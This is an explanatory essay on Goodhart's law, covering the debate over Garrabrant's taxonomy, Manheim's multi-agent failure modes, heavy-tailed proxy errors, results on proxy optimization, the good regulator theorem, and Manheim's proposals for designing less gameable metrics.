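In 2019 a reader of the forum LessWrong objected in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* that regressional Goodhart is not an example of Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average at every height, then height remains as good a guide among very tall people as it was before. On this view, regressional Goodhart is only the familiar point that people cannot perfectly optimize what they cannot perfectly measure. The reader preferred to reserve the name “Goodhart's law” for failures beyond this unavoidable error.

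In the model with equal variances, the expected goal value is half the score at every level, so that regularity never collapses. But the correlation between score and goal falls from 0.71 across all cases to about 0.32 among the top 2 percent of scores. The reader knew that correlations usually shrink this way, but doubted that Garrabrant had meant this. A regulator can still use the metric to predict outcomes, but will find it much less useful for ranking the very best candidates. The objection is therefore right about Goodhart's own subject, a relationship that stopped working for control, but the regressional kind still describes a real drawback of relying on a metric.

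The reader also found "adversarial" too broad and suggested dividing it by how the incentive goes wrong. An incentive can favor the right final result but still push people the wrong way at some point. For example, under a tax of 10 percent on incomes up to $50,000, and 15 percent of the whole income above that, someone who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, while someone who earns $51,000 keeps $43,350. A different problem arises when agents control the information, like executives who inflate reported earnings to collect a bonus.

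Manheim replied that the paper already included the caveat that the adversarial kind was less clear than the others. In his view, every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. That would explain why the category seems so broad, because it describes who caused the failure, while the other three describe how the metric broke. On whether regressional failures count as Goodhart's law, he mostly pointed to his other writing.

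A later proposal by Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, removes this mixture by treating all Goodhart problems as mistakes about which variables affect which, how strongly, or how much is random. The adversarial kind then becomes just one way conditions can change between learning about a system and acting on it. This is tidier, but it leaves out that an adversary will also respond to whatever a regulator does next, which the regulator needs to know.

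By the time of the LessWrong objection, Manheim had already tried to divide up the multi-agent cases. His *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists five kinds. In three of them, an opponent exploits the victim's metric, feeds the victim false or selective data, or takes control of a system the victim relies on. The energy company Enron exploited a metric when it used planned maintenance to manipulate prices in an electricity market whose rules it knew, and people who post fake reviews feed their victims false data.

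The other two kinds of failure can happen without an adversary. In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals waste resources competing with each other. Suppose two research teams have $100,000 each and are applying for a shared grant. If each spends $10,000 on its application, they might each get half the grant. If each spends $50,000, they still get half each, but each has $40,000 less for research.

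Manheim uses "accidental steering" for cases where agents together push a system past a limit that none of them would have reached alone. In one of his models, every agent's goal value is *a* plus the agents' combined activity if that total is at or below a threshold *T*, and *a* minus the total if it is higher. Suppose *a* and *T* are both 10. If three fishing fleets each land 3 tons, the total is 9 and the outcome for each fleet is 19. If each lands 4 tons, its own catch looks better, but the total is 12 and the outcome drops to −2. This can happen even if the fleets aren't selfish, because each can see only its own catch.

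## Whether the failure can be avoided

Manheim ends the Ribbonfarm essay by arguing that "you can't be careful enough" to prevent the failures he has described. Nobody can get a metric exactly right, because a metric is always simpler than the goal. People in the system work towards whatever the metric rewards, so their behavior drifts away from the goal, and the rewards then make the drift hard to reverse. Managers cannot avoid the problem by dropping metrics either, since Manheim thinks complex systems cannot be run without them.

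Manheim wrote in a reply to a reader, on the day the essay appeared, that the gap between an inexact metric and its goal "will widen as the system finds ways to optimize for the metric".

A widening gap between the metric and the goal does not necessarily do harm. In the regressional model with equal variances, when a regulator moves from a score of 4 to a score of 10, the gap grows from 2 to 5, but the expected outcome also improves from 2 to 5. Manheim grants that metrics make things better overall, to the extent that they encourage the system's true goals. His argument for inevitability does not establish whether the goal keeps rising, levels off or falls as people push the metric harder, which is what matters.

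### Light and heavy tails

Whether the failure can be avoided has a precise answer in one simple case, where the score equals the goal plus an error independent of the goal. The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how common very large errors are.

In a light tail, each further step quickly becomes much rarer. Among normally distributed values at least 4 standard deviations above the average, fewer than 1 in 100 reach 5, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) points out. In a heavy tail, extreme values stay fairly common. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², then 64 percent of the values above 4 are also above 5. People's heights have a light tail, and their fortunes have a heavy one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition, on which an error X is heavy-tailed if

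e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

In other words, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

They proved two results about a regulator who accepts only cases that score above a cutoff. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value of the accepted cases grows without limit as the cutoff rises. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, that value falls back to the average for all cases.

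An invented example shows how this happens. Half the proposals sent to a funder are worth 0 and half are worth 10, so a random pick is worth 5 on average. In the light-tailed version, the errors in the funder's scores are normal with standard deviation 5. In the heavy-tailed version, every error is at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds x is 1/x². The table gives the average worth of the proposals that score above each cutoff.

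| Cutoff | Light-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.1 |

To pass the highest cutoff, a good proposal needs an error above 990 and a worthless one needs an error above 1,000. With heavy tails these are almost equally likely, so passing is almost no evidence that a proposal is good. The funder still does no worse than picking at random, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that this always holds when the error is independent of the goal. But a funder who raises the cutoff from 11 to 1,000 loses nearly all the benefit of using the scores.

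When errors are heavy-tailed, a metric can be risky even if it correlates closely with the goal. By a rough rule that El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive, selecting less than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Their rough rule for normally distributed errors is much less strict, and under it a regulator could select about the top one in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99.

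Few people know which kind of tail their own metric has. Kwa and colleagues checked two AI models that score the output of language models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that the errors are independent of quality.

### When pushing harder does harm

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. If the goal and the error are both normal, the expected goal value among cases above a high cutoff m is approximately

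(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. The fraction is positive whenever the metric and the goal are positively correlated to begin with. Under these assumptions, a useful metric never turns harmful, however hard anyone pushes it. The correlation among the top scorers still fades to zero, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign.

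Their "strong" case, in which the goal falls to its lowest possible value, combines heavy-tailed errors with a link between large errors and low goal values. In a market, for example, a product's score might be its quality plus the seller's exaggeration, with the sellers of the worst products exaggerating most. In their model, quality averages 1 and cannot go below 0. With one choice of settings, products that score above 20 have an average quality of only about 1/400, far worse than a buyer would get on average by choosing at random.

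Optimizing a metric can also cause harm because resources are limited. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* builds on a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which people value several features of the world, a metric covers only some of them, and increasing any feature uses limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximizing the metric eventually pushes every feature it omits to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, someone could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature the metric includes.

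Whether maximizing a metric makes things worse depends on the starting point. Neth's example has two goods, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. Neither can go below 0, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The goal is x + y, but the metric is x alone. Maximizing the metric gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. People who started with 3 of each end up worse off, while people who started with 2 of each gain slightly.

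Neth gives two conditions for harm. Under the weaker one, Minimal Balance, the best achievable state has at least one feature that the metric omits above its minimum, so maximizing the metric cannot reach that state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the metric must then eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. *Constructing Goodhart* makes a similar point about a nail factory. If the factory's mold produces giant, useless nails, a smaller mold improves both the number of nails and their size. Maximizing the number does damage only once the size is already roughly right.

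Actual Balance seems plausible for most working schools, hospitals and firms, which already do many worthwhile things that no metric measures. But Neth's results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins, so a new metric could do good for years first.

All this supports a weaker claim than Manheim's. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024), John, Caldwell and colleagues describe proxy failure as an inherent risk. They argue that optimizing an inexact proxy creates a pressure that tends to make it diverge from the goal. How far they diverge, and how much that matters, varies from case to case.

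### Vague goals

The essay mostly blames metrics, but in the Ribbonfarm sequel of September 2016 Manheim puts part of the blame on goals. He gives the example of his own use of Twitter, where he had no clear aim and so was drawn to what he could count, such as followers and retweets. When he posted links to his work, he got more "engagement" by adding a picture of an interesting quotation. On checking the figures more closely, he found that people were clicking on the picture to read it and not visiting the link. Snarky comments likewise won retweets but led to few conversations with people he wanted to talk to.

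Manheim thinks organizations drift in the same way. People who do not know what their organization wants still have to justify their work, and they can do so with an easy number. Sales is his example of a department with a clear goal and a good metric, because a firm can count sales, adjust for profit and pay commission on the result. Even there, salespeople may promise customers cheap features that the engineers can deliver only by doing shoddy work.

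He also calls Goodhart's original sentence "false, at least sometimes". If a regulator could represent a system completely, agents would have no simplification to exploit, and the regularity would hold. He admits that no such model exists for a company, and adds that demanding one is unhelpful because managers must cope without it. This softens the essay's conclusion, though he still thinks some distortion is inevitable wherever metrics are simplified and people have their own goals.

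### The good regulator theorem

Manheim bases the claim about complete models on Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. He reads the paper as a proof that optimal control requires perfect prediction, but its theorem is narrower than that.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, the state of a system and the regulator's action together determine an outcome, and the best regulator is the one that makes outcomes most predictable. For a greenhouse, the state might be the weather, and the actions heating, opening the vents and doing nothing. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes heats and sometimes does nothing in the same weather. Both actions must lead to the same temperature, because otherwise the regulator could make temperatures more predictable by always choosing the action with the more common result. It would therefore do equally well with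 just one action for each kind of weather. So the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's state, which is all they mean by a model. They accept that other optimal regulators may not be models, but call those unnecessarily complex.

Under the theorem, a regulator that froze the greenhouse every day would count as optimal because the outcome would be predictable. The theorem is therefore little help with Goodhart's law, where the problem is getting the outcome you want.

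Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a math paper. He objects that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, and that the paper defines "model" so loosely that a device that only copies its input would qualify.

Wentworth's repaired version has four conditions. The regulator must maximize expected utility. Information must arrive in at least two stages, so that the regulator has to store something from the first. The regulator must have a reason to store as little as possible. The later information must determine which of many tasks the regulator faces, and the tasks must be varied enough that any difference in its beliefs about the system would matter for at least one of them. Wentworth proves that what the regulator stores must then be equivalent to its full set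 of probabilities for the system's possible states, given the early information. Similarly, a doctor with a very small notebook might have to decide what to record on Monday without knowing which questions about the patient will come up on Friday.

This is a model in the ordinary sense, but the result applies only to optimal regulators. A manager with a rough model may do much better than one with none. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model. Neither version of the theorem shows that an imperfect metric must fail.

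### Mission as a remedy

Manheim's remedy in the sequel comes from *Bureaucracy*, by the political scientist James Q. Wilson. Wilson asks whether an organization's managers can observe what the staff do, and whether they can observe the results. Metrics work badly unless managers can observe both, and Manheim suggests that education is such an easy target because both are hard to observe. Wilson's partial solution is a sense of mission, which leads staff to act as the head of the organization would in their place. Manheim thinks a strong enough mission might even align people without metrics, but he recommends using both.

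Manheim also wants a mission to give people a way to make the pie bigger instead of fighting over it. He cites a theorem by the economist Bengt Holmström, which he describes as being about dividing a fixed pie. But Holmström's problem also arises when the pie can grow. Suppose two partners split all their income equally, and one of them could do extra work that costs her $60 in effort and brings in $100. She would receive only $50, so she wouldn't do it, although the pair would be $40 better off if she did. A mission would help only if it made her care about her partner's share as well as her own.

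Manheim offers no evidence that missions reduce gaming. The Chicago teachers who changed answer sheets presumably knew what schools are for.

### Designing better metrics

By 2023 Manheim was more hopeful. In *Building less-flawed metrics* he writes that these problems "can often be avoided", and denies that metrics are "doomed to eventually fail". He still thinks people will be able to exploit metrics, so he keeps the essay's claim that a gap will remain, but he now treats the gap's size as something designers can influence.

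Manheim advises designers to agree on a coherent goal first, and then to imagine how people will game a proposed metric, which he calls pre-gaming. A school that counts the hours teachers spend in class, for example, gives them a reason to skimp on planning lessons. The school could require planning hours too, but each new rule leaves teachers less freedom to do what would help their pupils most.

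Using several measures can protect things that a single metric ignores. If a school's rating is half reading and half arithmetic, art and science count for nothing. Adding even a crude measure of time spent on art makes it less tempting to cut the subject. But extra tests take up more class time, and they do not help if pupils can cheat on all of them in the same way.

Combining measures or groups into one figure can also mislead. Suppose richer pupils average 80 at one school and 78 at another, while poorer pupils average 60 and 58. If richer pupils make up 20 percent of the first school and 80 percent of the second, the overall averages are 64 and 74. The second school looks better even though the first does better with both groups. Manheim therefore suggests sometimes leaving the figures separate.

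Other tools make it harder for people to know what to game. Secrecy works as long as people understand the goal. Pupils can prepare for an exam without seeing the questions, for example, because they know which subject it will test. Secrecy suits a metric that is used only once, because after the first use people work out what was rewarded.

A firm can make gaming less profitable by choosing at random which figure decides a bonus. Suppose padding one figure takes $200 worth of effort and earns a $500 bonus. If the firm will instead draw one of four figures at random to decide the bonus, the expected reward for padding that figure falls to $125, less than the effort is worth. But this also reduces the reward for honest effort to improve that figure, and staff may think a lottery is unfair.

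An evaluator can also choose the metric after the work is done, when it is too late for anyone to aim for it. But managers may then pick whichever metric justifies a decision they have already made. Manheim suggests publishing a list of measures beforehand and allowing only for some to be dropped or reweighted later, ideally by an outsider. Feedback still arrives late, which makes it a weaker incentive.

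The results on heavy tails support another of his suggestions, to limit maximization. In the funding example, a funder who stopped at a cutoff of 11 would have avoided almost all the loss. A firm can pay a bonus for reaching a sales target instead of paying for every extra sale, which gives staff less reason to pester customers. But people may stop trying once they reach the target, and a limit can itself become a target. When regulators capped airline crews' working hours and airlines began logging them, the airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

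It is also hard to know when to stop. Neth considers halting whenever progress on the goal starts to reverse, but this requires some way to detect the reversal, and people often adopt a metric because they have no way to do so. A decline may also show up late or have another cause.

Finally, managers can give up on a metric. They can often keep the measure without attaching rewards to it, for example by using performance figures to find strong employees who could mentor weaker ones. This takes restraint. Manheim describes a British reading check for six-year-olds that was meant to identify struggling readers, but officials soon used it to judge teachers and schools.

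Manheim reports no trial of any of these tools. In a table, he marks which of them he expects to help or harm qualities such as cost, simplicity and fairness, but he does not estimate how much gaming any tool would prevent. His list of options and trade-offs is sensible, but it gives a designer little help in choosing among them.

Cedric Chin, who writes about business on his site Commoncog, complains that Goodhart's law describes a problem but not what to do about it. He finds more use in an observation he traces to the statistician Brian Joiner, that people under pressure to hit a number can improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. He concludes that managers should make both kinds of distortion difficult and give people enough slack to improve the system. His complaint is fair to Manheim's 2016 essay, which ends with a warning, but less fair to Manheim's 2023 paper. But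 most of the tools in that paper are meant to stop people from gaming a score, and few help them improve it legitimately.
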